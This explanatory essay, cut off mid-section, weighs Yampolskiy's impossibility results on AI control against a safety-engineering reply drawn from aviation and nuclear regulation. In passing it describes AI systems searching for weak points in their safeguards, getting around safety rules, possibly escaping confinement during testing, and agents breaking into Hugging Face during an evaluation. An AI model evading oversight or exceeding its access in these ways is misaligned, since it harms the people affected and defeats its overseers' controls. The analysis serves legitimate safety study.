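# Good-enough safety engineering as a reply to the claim that AI cannot be made safe

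## The impossibility argument and the engineering reply

AI safety research tries to stop artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Most researchers in the field work on methods for training a system to behave well, testing it before release, and detecting when it goes wrong. A smaller group argues from theorems in computer science that no such method could ever work completely. These theorems are impossibility results, which prove that no procedure can solve a certain problem. Alan Turing proved one of the earliest in 1936, showing that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever.

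Some of the researchers who make this argument conclude that nobody should build advanced AI. "Advanced AI" here means artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most kinds of mental work, and superintelligence, which would surpass them. A common reply is that people fly even though nobody can prove an aircraft safe either.

### The argument, premise by premise

The researcher most closely associated with the impossibility argument is Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, complains that his colleagues take it for granted that people can control such systems, although computer scientists normally check that a problem has a solution before they spend resources on solving it. He puts the burden of proof on anyone who claims that control is possible. The argument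 runs as follows:

1. No general method can verify, predict or fully control an advanced AI system.
2. So nobody can guarantee that such a system is safe.
3. Where human extinction is at stake, anything short of a guarantee is too little.
4. So nobody should build such a system.

What "fully control" means depends on the kind of control, and Yampolskiy distinguishes four, using the example of a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. Under explicit control, the car stops at once, even in the middle of the motorway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe spot. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for an order, and stops at a gym because it calculates that the passenger would benefit from a workout. Yampolskiy claims that moving along this range trades people's control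 against their safety, and that no point on it guarantees both.

He states the second and third premises almost side by side in his introduction. He writes that the best anyone can hope for is "safer AI, but ultimately not 100% safe AI", and that this is not enough when the risk is existential, meaning that it threatens humanity's survival or long-term prospects. Later he says more bluntly that for existential impacts "there is no such thing as partial safety". One reason he gives is that people will get only one chance at the hardest version of the problem.

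He deliberately addresses the hardest version of the problem, a superintelligence that repeatedly improves itself, reasoning that a solution for it would also cover the easier cases. He leaves the average and easy cases to later work, and grants that programmers can already verify, line by line, a program that plays noughts and crosses. The premises are therefore strongest for a kind of system that does not yet exist, and extending them to less capable systems requires a further argument.

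Yampolskiy's conclusion in this paper is more cautious than his reputation suggests. He asks only that limited moratoriums and partial bans on certain types of AI be considered, and he wants more money for safety research because people can make AI safer in proportion to their efforts. The publicity for his book *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* is more strongly worded. Taylor & Francis' *There is no Proof that AI can be Controlled* paraphrases him as warning that nobody should develop AI without proof that it can be controlled. Even this warning does not cover everything called AI. According to Viet Nam News' *AI tools can bring benefits, but superintelligence poses different risks* (2026), he told the World Knowledge Forum in Seoul that he recommended narrow tools for specific problems, such as protein folding, and objected to general superintelligence and to agents that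 act on their own.

In the controllability paper, Yampolskiy describes an equilibrium in which designers trade some of a system's capability for some control over it, and he allows that such a system could be very beneficial and carry only limited risk. That is hard to reconcile with a flat denial of partial safety. Perhaps he denies partial safety only for superintelligence, in which case premise 3 applies to fewer systems than premise 1 does.

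### What the theorems rule out

A large and mixed collection of results supports the first premise. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) surveys them and grades each by whether anyone has proved it. Under Rice's theorem, a generalisation of Turing's result, no procedure can decide, for every program, any non-trivial question about how that program behaves. Several of the surveyed results derive from this theorem, and these are the ones the survey lists as coming from AI safety research.

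| Result | What it rules out | Grade from Brcic and Yampolskiy |
|---|---|---|
| Unverifiability | Nobody can check every proof, program or intelligent agent with complete certainty. | Proven |
| Uncontainability | No procedure can recognise in advance every program that will harm people. | Proven |
| Unpredictability | People cannot precisely and consistently predict the actions of a system smarter than they are, even if they know its goals. | Proven, not rigorously; depends on the meaning of "superhuman" |
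| Uncontrollability | Humanity cannot stay safely in control while benefiting from a superior intelligence. | Proven, not rigorously, and under degenerate conditions |
| Uninterruptibility | Under certain conditions nobody can switch an intelligent agent off. | Open, apart from limited cases |
| Unexplainability | Some decisions of an intelligent system have no explanation that is both fully accurate and comprehensible. | Not proven |
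| Incomprehensibility | No human can completely understand a fully accurate explanation of certain decisions. | Proven only for one narrow meaning of "comprehend" |
| Limits on value alignment | No way of combining many people's competing aims meets every reasonable requirement. | Proven |
| Limits on preference deduction | Nobody can work out a person's preferences from behaviour alone, without extra assumptions. | Proven |
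| Reward corruption | Without simplifying assumptions, designers cannot rule out faults in the reward signal from which a system learns. | Proven |
| Ambiguity of language | Nobody can make instructions in ordinary language perfectly unambiguous. | Proven under strict assumptions |

The grades matter because uncontrollability, the result with the most alarming name, is among the weaker ones. Its proof relies on the self-contradictory order "Disobey!", which a machine can neither obey nor disobey without breaking it. Brcic and Yampolskiy point out that the same proof covers any sufficiently complex agent, including humans, and even a person's attempt to control herself. The result therefore gives little reason to single out AI, since it applies equally to airline pilots and reactor operators.

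The argument from unverifiability is stronger. Yampolskiy (2016), in *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability*, argues that any checker of proofs or programs needs a checker, which needs another, so confidence can rise without reaching certainty. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) contains a theorem that no universal procedure for certifying the safety of a highly expressive AGI can be infallible (never wrong), complete (able to reach a verdict on every system) and tractable (able to finish with realistic computing power) at once. The title of *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) states a related limit on screening AI agents.

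As worded, these theorems do not rule out every kind of inspection. The 2026 theorem does not rule out an inspector who gives up infallibility by accepting a small rate of error, or one who gives up completeness by refusing to certify any system she cannot analyse.

Yampolskiy grants much of this. His 2016 paper ends with the hope that probabilistic checking can supply "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) notes that its result leaves statistical prediction possible, and compares this to forecasting a physical process without knowing what each atom will do. In their survey, Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that proofs of complete safety are out of reach but that "probabilistic guarantees are attainable", and then ask how much would be enough. The theorems do not answer that question. They support the argument only as far as premise 2, and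 its conclusion also depends on premise 3.

### The engineering reply

In the controllability paper, Yampolskiy counts engineering among the disciplines that support his position. He quotes the engineer M. Rodd, who considers it a simple fact of the profession that "anything that can fail, will fail". Defenders of the engineering reply accept this but draw a different conclusion from it.

Proponents of the engineering reply argue that nobody has ever guaranteed the safety of an aircraft, a bridge or a nuclear reactor, or needed to. Regulators set a limit on how often accidents of a given severity may happen. Engineers estimate the accident rate, add protections until the estimate falls below that limit, and tell operators under what conditions the estimate holds. A system that meets the limit goes into service, though everyone involved knows that it could fail. On this view, AI developers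 should do the same, and the lack of a guarantee is no more a reason to abandon AI than it was to abandon flight.

Defenders of the reply can therefore accept premises 1 and 2 but reject premise 3. They read premise 3 as setting the acceptable probability of extinction at zero, while they would set it at some very small number above zero. They can also argue that an impossibility theorem is only a claim about the worst case. The fact that every checking method fails on some program doesn't show how often a good method fails on the programs that developers actually build.

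Rejecting premise 3 does not show that any AI system is safe enough. Developers no longer have to prove that harm is impossible, but they must still show that it is sufficiently improbable, and the reply does not help a developer who cannot.

### The vocabulary of safety engineering

A *hazard* is anything that could cause harm, such as a pan of hot oil on a stove. The *risk* depends on how likely the oil is to burn someone and how bad the burn would be. A cook can lower the risk by turning the handle inwards, even though the hazard is still there.

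*Risk tolerance* is the highest probability of a given harm, per hour, year or use, that a regulator or operator accepts. A town council might allow houses on land that floods about once a century but refuse them on land that floods every five years. The council can decide that the houses are worth the risk without claiming that the land is safe. Limits for aircraft and reactors take the same form, but the accepted probabilities are much lower.

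Engineers check whether a design meets such a limit using *probabilistic risk assessment*, in which they estimate the probability of an accident by combining the probabilities of the events that lead to it. Suppose an alarm clock fails on one morning in 100, and its owner oversleeps one time in 10 when nothing wakes her. If the two events are unrelated, she oversleeps because of a failed alarm on 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/1,000 of mornings, or about once in three years. In general, the second factor must be the probability of oversleeping *given* that the alarm did not ring. If she tends to forget to set the alarm after late parties, which also make her sleep longer, that factor is well above 1/10, and multiplying by 1/10 underestimates the risk.

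*Defence in depth* means using several protections, so that harm requires all of them to fail. Parents keep medicines in a childproof bottle, inside a locked cabinet, high on a wall, so a toddler would have to get past all three protections. But if a tired adult leaves the open bottle on the kitchen table, all three fail at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and much of the skill in designing layers lies in finding what could cause one.

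Every estimate of this kind holds only under certain conditions. A system's *operating envelope* is the stated set of conditions under which it has been shown to be safe, and it may not be used outside them. For example, a manufacturer rates a ladder for a maximum load on firm, level ground. Two people might climb it together on ice without getting hurt, but the manufacturer's tests don't show that this is safe.

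A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. A teacher who wants to take a class swimming might have to convince the head that the trip is safe enough, and would point to the depth of the pool, the lifeguards' certificates and a record of which pupils can swim. The head can challenge any part of the argument, for example by objecting that the swimming tests are two years old. If the teacher moves the trip from the pool to the sea, she has to make a new case.

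### Where the two sides part

Both sides accept that certainty is impossible. They disagree about whether the methods just described can do for advanced AI what they have done for other dangerous technologies, and the answer depends on six questions.

1. Do the impossibility theorems rule out probabilistic safety as well as guarantees? They concern every possible program, whereas developers choose which programs to build.
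2. Can anyone show that an AI system has a very small probability of catastrophic failure? Testing can reveal common faults fairly quickly, but a fault that appears once in a billion uses may never turn up in a test.
3. Do layers of protection around an AI system fail independently? If developers use one AI model to monitor another, and both learned from similar data, the two may share blind spots.
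4. Can operators keep a general-purpose system within tested conditions? People want such a system largely because they can give it tasks that nobody foresaw.
5. Does the comparison with aircraft and reactors survive when the system itself searches for the weak points in its safeguards? Metal fatigue does not study the inspection schedule. A misaligned system, one that pursues ends its developers did not intend, might do something close to that, and engineers call such a search for the conditions under which safeguards fail adversarial optimisation. The whole reply leans most heavily on this question, since a search of this kind could upset the probability estimates, the independence of the layers and the limits of the envelope together.
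6. What probability of catastrophe would be tolerable, who has the standing to accept it for everybody else, and have developers shown that their systems stay below it?

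## The case that good-enough safety is enough

Defenders of the engineering reply usually begin by defining "safe". In *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (2025), Ibrahim Habli, a safety researcher at the University of York, defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". He includes "unacceptable" because complex technologies are rarely safe in any absolute sense, as most engineers would recognise. He traces this way of defining safety to William Lowrance's 1976 work on acceptable risk, so it was not invented to suit AI developers.

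On Habli's definition, a system may be safe even if its developer cannot guarantee anything about it, and anyone who wants to ban it has to show that the remaining risk is unacceptable. The definition doesn't settle whether that risk is acceptable. Habli treats acceptability as a social judgement, in which engineers estimate the risk and the people exposed to it have a say in whether to bear it.

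One can accept the other side's theorems and still reach the same position. Haider argues in *The Impossibility of AI Containment* that nobody can fully predict a superintelligence or ensure that it meets safety requirements in every possible scenario. One proof behind this claim, which Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues published in 2021, concerns a program that can run any other program and has a harmful routine somewhere in its code. A procedure that could always tell whether the program will reach that routine would also solve the halting problem, which Turing proved unsolvable.

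Most safety engineers would readily accept Haider's conclusion that, if perfect containment is impossible, the money, time and computing power that people put into pursuing it would do more good elsewhere. Developers should detect departures from expected behaviour and correct them before they do much harm, rather than try to prevent every unforeseen behaviour. Haider suggests monitoring running systems, having people review their decisions, and using formal proofs where they help, and recommends accepting "approximations with a small but non-zero error rate".

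This is a good argument about where to spend effort once a superintelligence exists, which is the case Haider's advice addresses. It is weaker as an argument for building one, and Haider also hopes that an early warning will keep people from rushing into development. Error rates of one in three and one in a billion are both non-zero, and Haider gives no reason to expect the lower one. To learn what error rate is low enough, defenders of the reply look to industries that have had to specify one.

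### How regulators license dangerous machines

The best-known number comes from aviation, and its derivation is surprisingly rough. As the International Federation of Airworthiness explains it, the calculation began with accident statistics and the proposition that failures of aircraft systems accounted for about a tenth of accidents, which came to four accidents per 10 million flight hours. Regulators wanted to do better than that, so they set an objective of less than one per 10 million hours for all of an aircraft's systems together. They then assumed that a typical large aircraft has 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident, such as losing all power to the controls. Sharing the objective equally among them gives each a limit of one in a billion per flight hour:

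1/10,000,000 ÷ 100 = 1/1,000,000,000

Regulators call a failure condition "extremely improbable" if an aircraft flying without a break would encounter it only about once in 114,000 years.

This well-known aviation safety limit rests on a past accident rate, a wish to improve on it and a round guess at the number of things that can go wrong. It also allows some accidents. If the world's airlines flew 50 million hours in a year and only just met the overall objective, failures of aircraft systems would cause about five accidents that year, and people don't generally take that as proof that flying is unacceptable.

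Regulators of nuclear power accept larger probabilities, partly because there are far fewer reactors than flights. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) aims to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core to at most 1 in 10,000 for each year the reactor runs. The NRC calls this goal "subsidiary" because it stands in for more basic limits on the risk to public health. In 1996 the NRC's advisory committee recommended making it a fundamental goal, and the staff recommended postponing the decision.

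A damaged core does the public little harm if the radioactive material stays inside the containment building, so US practice includes a stricter figure for how often the material escapes. EPRI, the research institute of the US electricity industry, gives an objective of one in 100,000 per year for a large early release, one that happens before people nearby can evacuate. EPRI also argues that a plant that only just meets these subsidiary figures does significantly better than the NRC's health objectives require.

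The commission once considered a third figure, a one-in-a-million chance per reactor-year of any large release. According to the NRC (1998), its staff studied the proposal and concluded that they could not turn it into a workable guideline, because the result would have been stricter than the safety goals it was meant to support.

These goals also allow for accidents. A fleet of 400 reactors that only just met them would have one case of core damage about every 25 years and one large early release about every 250 years.

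British regulators rely less on a fixed number. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) explains that much of British safety regulation requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable". An operator who can reduce a risk has to do so unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. A sawmill owner has to buy a £2,000 guard that would prevent a serious injury every few years, but she doesn't have to spend £20 million on robots to prevent one bruised thumb. The rule is in one respect tougher than a numerical limit, because an operator who has met the limit must still make any cheap improvement that remains.

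Even then some risk remains, which engineers call residual risk. Feakins and colleagues point out that a nuclear plant always carries some risk of a radiological spill, because its function requires working with radioactive material. Someone responsible for the plant has to decide whether to accept that risk or spend more on reducing it.

### From component failures to an accident rate

A limit of one in a billion is too low to check by flying aircraft and counting crashes, so engineers calculate the rate from the failures of parts, often with a fault tree. They start from the accident and work backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. If several things must all go wrong, they multiply the probabilities, as with the alarm clock and its owner. If any one of several things is enough, they add them, which is accurate when the probabilities are very small.

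An imaginary airliner cannot steer without hydraulic pressure. Two main pumps and one backup supply the pressure, and all of it passes through one valve. Every flight lasts an hour, and mechanics repair a failed main pump before the next flight. The aircraft loses pressure if all three pumps fail or if the valve jams shut.

The backup pump does nothing on a normal flight, so if it fails, nobody notices until mechanics test it, which they do every 200 flight hours. On average, 100 flight hours have passed since the last test. If the pump fails at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour, the probability that it has already failed is about 100 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 100.

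| Event | Calculation | Probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| A particular main pump fails | From tests of pumps | 1 in 10,000 |
| Both main pumps fail on the same flight | 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 | 1 in 100 million |
| The backup is dead as well | 1/100,000,000 × 1/100 | 1 in 10 billion |
| The valve jams shut | From tests and experience of valves | 5 in 10 billion |
| The aircraft loses all pressure | 1 in 10 billion + 5 in 10 billion | 6 in 10 billion |

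The limit is one in a billion, or 10 in 10 billion, so the design passes.

It would still not get a certificate. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a guidance circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, refers to a "no-single-failure requirement" that applies alongside the probabilities. No single failure may bring down the aircraft, however rare that failure is, and here one jammed valve would. So the designer adds a second valve on a separate pipe. Both valves would now have to jam on the same flight, which is so improbable that it adds almost nothing to the sum, and the total falls to 1 in 10 billion.

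Fault trees are useful because they let engineers calculate a failure rate that is too low to measure from one they can measure. In the example, a manufacturer who runs 100 pumps for 1,000 hours each can expect about ten failures, which is enough for a reasonable estimate of a rate of 1 in 10,000. Measuring a rate of 1 in 10 billion directly would take more than a million years of flying. Defenders of the engineering reply have this kind of calculation in mind when they say that people can know an accident is very improbable without ever having seen it.

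The result depends on things outside the aircraft. If an airline saves money by testing the backup only every 2,000 hours, the probability that the backup is dead rises to nearly 1 in 10. The failure rate of the whole design is then about one in a billion, the most it is allowed, even though the hardware hasn't changed. One batch of contaminated fluid could also disable all three pumps at once, a common-cause failure that the multiplication leaves out.

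### Requirements that a low probability cannot waive

The valve couldn't be excused by a low number. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) compare two kinds of safety analysis across five industries and find something similar in each. Most of the team works at SaferAI, an organisation that studies how to manage the risks of AI.

In a deterministic analysis, engineers pick a limited set of severe accidents, make pessimistic assumptions about everything else, and check whether the system can withstand them. The result is pass or fail, with no estimate of how likely the accidents are. In a probabilistic analysis, engineers list every credible accident they can think of, use realistic assumptions, and estimate how often each will happen and how much harm it will do.

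| Sector | Deterministic part | Probabilistic part |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The plant must withstand fixed accidents, such as a broken coolant pipe, while the worst single failure of a safety system happens at the same time. | Engineers model thousands of accident sequences, from core damage to the effects on public health. |
| Aviation | The aircraft must still climb if an engine fails at the most critical point of take-off. | Manufacturers and operators rate the probability and severity of each hazard. |
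| Cybersecurity | Analysts score known weaknesses by severity, largely ignoring how likely an attack is. | Firms and insurers simulate attacks to estimate the expected loss per year. |
| Finance | Banks must survive fixed scenarios, such as a severe recession. | Banks estimate, for example, the loss that they will exceed on only one day in 20. |
| US Navy submarines | Engineers must prove with verifiable evidence that the hull stays watertight and the boat can recover from flooding. | Engineers estimate probabilities only for new hazards, such as lithium-ion batteries. |

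Fields differ widely in how much they rely on probability estimates. SUBSAFE, the US Navy's submarine safety programme, doesn't use them for certification, on the grounds that nobody can verify them. Its inspectors accept only facts that someone has observed, measured or tested, and a submarine without such evidence isn't certified, however good the workmanship. Banks are near the other end. Their standard measure, value at risk, gives a loss that they will probably not exceed, but not how large the loss could be on days when they do. Banks therefore use a second measure for the average loss on those days, and regulators add the fixed scenarios as a backstop.

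This comparison supports the engineering reply's central point, because no one in any of the five sectors has to prove that a disaster is impossible. Even the deterministic requirements cover only particular events under stated assumptions. For example, an airliner must survive the loss of one engine at take-off, but the rule does not cover the loss of both. Yampolskiy, by contrast, asks for a guarantee that covers everything a system might ever do.

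The comparison also makes the reply harder to satisfy. A developer who says that good-enough safety is enough, and who has in mind a low estimated probability and nothing else, is asking for easier treatment than an aircraft manufacturer gets. Touzet and colleagues conclude that regulators should demand deterministic proofs of safety for the most severe AI risks, and they don't think that developers can currently supply them. They give several reasons:

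- A general-purpose system has so many possible behaviours, some of which nobody foresaw, that engineers cannot draw up a complete list of accidents for it to withstand.
- AI models can find ways around safety rules, so that even a well-defined boundary may not hold.
- Nobody can directly test some of the worst outcomes, such as people losing control of a system.

All of these stem from the way developers make such systems. Engineers build a reactor from parts they can examine separately, and they know the physical laws that govern each one. Developers produce an AI model through an automatic search over billions of adjustable numbers, so it has few parts that they can test separately, as engineers can test a pump.

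Touzet and colleagues make two claims that their own survey doesn't support. They say every sector has deterministic guarantees against unacceptable events, but cybersecurity, the sector most like AI, uses severity scores for software weaknesses, which guarantee nothing. They also argue that the probability of some AI harms "must be zero" and present this as common practice elsewhere, which is not quite right. A submarine that has passed every SUBSAFE inspection can still sink. A deterministic rule requires a design to survive a chosen event, which is much weaker than making harm impossible, so defenders of the engineering reply can accept such rules without accepting the demand for zero risk.

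They can also point out that engineers have long dealt with risks whose probabilities nobody knows. So many factors can lead to an emergency evacuation that the FAA considers its probability impossible to determine. The agency still lets airliners fly, but it requires particular design features or demonstrations of reliability for emergency lighting and escape equipment. In its older circular, FAA (1988), the agency warned that a single design technique is seldom adequate, and it listed safety margins for "undefined or unforeseeable adverse conditions" among the techniques. The NRC similarly uses defence in depth to deal with uncertainty in nuclear regulation, and counts intentional events among those that defence in depth guards against.

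### Carrying the methods over to frontier AI

The most developed attempt to apply all this to AI is *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), from Habli's group at York. It proposes a single approach for AI systems of varying capability, autonomy and criticality. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The University of York's summary, *The BIG Argument*, explicitly includes frontier models, the most capable general-purpose ones. On this view, the established norms of safety assurance still apply to a chatbot that can write computer code, even though it is an unusual thing to have to make safe.

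Feakins and colleagues, all from York's doctoral training centre for safe AI, argue that frontier AI is safety-critical in some uses, meaning that its failure could kill people or seriously damage property or the environment. They therefore see engineers' existing methods for safety-critical systems as the natural place to start, and say that anyone who uses the name of one of these methods should also adopt its substance.

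Feakins and colleagues think that many AI researchers have borrowed only the name "safety case". British nuclear regulation has used safety cases since 1965, and operators are supposed to keep them up to date from the first design to the final shutdown. AI researchers have mostly sketched arguments that a finished model is ready for release. Feakins and colleagues object that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout development, "not because when planes are tested they do not crash". Engineers do test what happens when a bird hits a propeller, but by then they have done most of what makes the aircraft safe.

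One example is the risk that a model will help someone make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. The best remedy would be to remove the hazard by taking everything relevant out of the model's training text, but there is too much text for that to work completely. Developers can then train the model with human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. This too is imperfect, so they can add further training meant to catch harmful requests that still get through. A named person then either accepts the remaining risk or pays for more protection, and the developer records each step.

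An engineer would treat a toxic chemical in a factory in much the same way. But the example gives no probability that the model will help a weapon-maker, before or after the additional training, and Feakins and colleagues expect many quantitative methods to work poorly on frontier AI. They show convincingly that the procedure carries over to AI, but it is much less clear that the fault tree does. Aircraft manufacturers rely on the fault tree to justify risk figures like one in a billion.

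Human extinction poses a further difficulty because risk depends partly on severity, and Feakins and colleagues note that the severity of extinction would appear to be infinite. They suggest that the British rule eases the problem. A defender of the impossibility argument might doubt this, because the rule compares the cost of a precaution with its benefit, and no cost is disproportionate to an infinite benefit. Applied literally, the rule would require developers to keep adding precautions forever. The obvious solution is to give extinction a very large but finite severity, but somebody then has to choose the figure.

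Habli's interests also limit how much his support counts here. His examples are driverless cars and medical diagnosis, and he complains of an "unhealthy fixation on existential threats". He is confident that AI developers should adopt the habits of safety engineers, but this is a weaker claim than saying those habits would be enough to make a superintelligence safe. People who cite him against Yampolskiy should not confuse the two claims.

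### Learning from accidents

Engineers did not get their methods right at the start. Defenders of the reply think this strengthens their case, because it means an industry can begin with imperfect safety and improve.

The usual example is Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania that suffered a partial meltdown in 1979. In Live Science's *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, Akhil Bhardwaj, who studies organisational disasters at the University of Bath, recounts how a fairly minor cooling malfunction escalated. Investigators found that the instruments and alarms had design flaws and that training had not prepared the operators for an emergency. By the end of the year, the industry had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to improve safety across all its plants. It had a selfish reason, since public support for nuclear power had fallen from 69% in 1977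 to 46%. After the much worse accident at Chernobyl in 1986, operators around the world upgraded their reactor designs and training, and countries built international monitoring networks.

The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island changed reactor safety analysis as well as equipment. Engineers had first applied fault trees to a whole reactor in a 1975 US study, but most safety work still meant checking that a plant could withstand a few fixed accidents. As Touzet and colleagues recount, those checks were poor at predicting chains of small equipment failures and human mistakes like the one at Three Mile Island. The newer methods were well suited to predicting such chains, and their influence grew quickly after the accident.

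In a more recent case from aviation, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, and the US Congress responded with a law on aircraft certification in 2020. The FAA's 2024 circular carries out the law's instruction that manufacturers clearly document certain failure modes and the time pilots need to respond to them. Certification had let a dangerous design through, and regulators tightened the process after people died. Readers may disagree about whether this example of the engineering reply is reassuring.

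It is hard to say how much of the improvement in safety came from this kind of learning. Touzet and colleagues describe "dramatic safety gains" in nuclear power and aviation but claim only that risk modelling is part of the explanation. Better materials and richer operators presumably helped too. Bhardwaj adds that cooperation among nuclear companies worked only because public authorities backed it and could check what the companies did. AI developers who want to claim the same track record would need similar arrangements.

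### What the reply takes for granted

Safety engineers can usually say how a thing fails. The figure of 1 in 10,000 for a pump, for example, comes from hundreds of others that its manufacturer has watched wear out. Habli thinks this analysis is feasible, though challenging, for an AI tool with one specific purpose, but he is less hopeful about general-purpose models. Their developers often deliberately avoid stating a purpose, and the businesses that use them often can't examine the model or its training data closely enough to judge how likely it is to cause harm. The methods for unknown probabilities help with this only up to a point, because the FAA at least knew the purpose of an emergency exit.

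People can learn from an accident only if they survive it. The Three Mile Island accident frightened the nuclear industry into reform without destroying it. Bhardwaj mentions an AI system that hacked a government healthcare website in Australia. If AI accidents stay about that size, developers can investigate each one and correct the fault. Yampolskiy worries that people will get only one chance with a superintelligence, with nobody left to learn from a failure. A defender of good-enough safety has to claim either that smaller accidents will come first and will resemble the large one, or that the precautions will work the first time.

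The fault tree also treats failures as a matter of chance. The two main pumps fail together on only one flight in 100 million because their failures are independent. Cybersecurity is the one sector in the comparison where treating failures this way is plainly wrong, since attackers study the defences and change their methods. Touzet and colleagues report that estimates based on past attacks quickly go out of date. A saboteur on the imaginary airliner would disable the backup pump just after its test, when nobody would check it for another 200 hours, and then try to disable the other two. Nobody could calculate his chance of success from the fault tree.

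## The case that good-enough safety is not enough for AI

Yampolskiy has heard the engineering reply to his impossibility results many times. In September 2026, he said on Nate Hagens's podcast, The Great Simplification, that some colleagues say of course no software is safe, and ask why he bothers to say so. Others expect AI to help them make AI safe when the time comes. He doesn't regard either answer as a counterargument.

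Yampolskiy rejects the engineering reply for any superintelligence, however good the safeguards. Other critics think engineers' methods could work for AI, but only if the system isn't working against its developers or isn't too capable.

### A machine that must never slip

In a 2024 interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast, Roman Yampolskiy compared controlling a superintelligence to building a "perpetual safety machine". A perpetual motion machine would run forever without fuel, which physics forbids. A perpetual safety machine would keep a superintelligence safe forever, even as it learned, rewrote its own code and dealt with people who wanted to misuse it. When Fridman asked about the next hundred years, Yampolskiy answered that developers would have to write the most complex software in history, get it right on the first try, and keep it free of bugs for a century or more.

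He grants that developers may do a good job with the next few models, and that defenders can keep up with attackers for a while. But he points out that humanity can't be replaced the way a credit card can after its details leak.

Fridman objected that making a model do something unintended is very different from making it kill billions of people. Yampolskiy replied that every failure so far has been small only because the models could not do much damage, and that the damage will grow with their capability. His reply only partly answers the objection, because more capability makes the worst possible failure worse without turning every bug into a catastrophe. Engineers need only make the catastrophic failures rare enough.

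The comparison with perpetual motion is also too strong. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a group of language models to extract the premises behind opinions in Fridman's interviews, and two people checked the results for a sample of speakers. The models identified an unstated premise in Yampolskiy's case, that nobody has ever kept a complex software system free of bugs indefinitely. That may well be true, but it is a generalisation from experience, whereas perpetual motion would break a law of physics. The theorems don't fill this gap, because they concern only the worst case. Yampolskiy can still fairly say that small risks add up over a long enough period unless people keep reducing them.

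Koçak and colleagues also compared his reasoning with that of Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who told Fridman that gradual development and countermeasures would keep the catastrophic risks manageable. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about the current state of the technology, but they disagree about how fast capability will arrive and whether people can recover from failures. If LeCun is right about recovery, AI developers can learn from accidents much as the nuclear industry did after Three Mile Island.

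Developers used to test an AI system and then decide whether to release it. Yampolskiy's best argument against good-enough safety is that a sufficiently capable system could escape during the test, before anyone had made that decision. He and his colleagues were early advocates of confining AI systems, for example by denying them direct access to hardware and limiting who can interact with them. He told The Great Simplification that developers now do roughly this, and that it makes their systems "safer, not safe". Confinement gives developers more time, but perhaps not during testing, when they most need it.

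Engineers learn much of what they know about a design by pushing prototypes until they fail. An aircraft test flight can kill the crew and people on the ground, but pushing a superintelligence until it fails could put everyone on Earth at risk, so engineers couldn't safely learn about it this way.

A milder version has already happened. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents were taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation at the time. The incident shows that a test can do harm outside the laboratory. LeCun's side can also cite it, since people were able to investigate it afterwards.

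Yampolskiy also answers the objection that people are no safer than software. He agrees that nobody has created a safe human, despite morals, ethics and lie detectors. Employees still steal data and spouses still cheat. Societies cope because people have roughly equal power, so a group can restrain one dangerous member, and he expects a superintelligence to end that equality. This argument is better than the one from perpetual motion because it gives a reason to treat AI differently from other things whose safety nobody can guarantee. It also suggests that ordinary precautions might work for systems that people can still overpower.

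### Probes, reactors and computer security

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also think that anyone who builds a superintelligence will lose control of it. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare alignment, making a system pursue the goals its developers intend, with three difficult kinds of engineering.

- Engineers can't reach a space probe after launch to repair it, so a fault that their tests missed can end the mission.
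- A nuclear reaction feeds on itself, and if it leaves its narrow safe range it can run away faster than operators can respond.
- Attackers search a computer system for the odd input that its designers never considered.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that alignment combines the difficulties of space probes, nuclear reactors and computer security. Defenders of the engineering reply might answer that people do fly probes, run reactors and bank online. But people manage these things partly because they can recover from failures. A space agency that loses a probe can build another, and a bank can refund a customer. The comparisons show that alignment is likely to be hard. To conclude that good-enough safety is out of reach, one also has to believe that people could not recover from the first serious failure.

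### The climber and the chalk

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, go further and argue that safeguards might make things worse. They present this as a puzzle, a series of plausible steps leading to a conclusion almost everyone will want to reject.

Their example is a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for some chalk, which will improve her grip. The chalk won't save her, but it will let her climb higher, so that when she falls she may die instead of breaking a few bones. Anyone who is sure of all this shouldn't give her the chalk. For AI, the argument has four premises:

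1. A safety failure will happen at some point. Cappelen and colleagues have in mind an event that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful one expects AI to be when it first fails, the worse one should expect the outcome to be.
3. Safeguards raise the level of power that one should expect AI to have reached by then.
4. People shouldn't do something if they expect it to make things worse.

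Suppose, for illustration, that a failure in the first generation of dangerous systems would kill 10,000 people, and that the toll grows tenfold with each generation. If safeguards delay the first failure from the second generation to the fourth, it kills 10 million people instead of 100,000.

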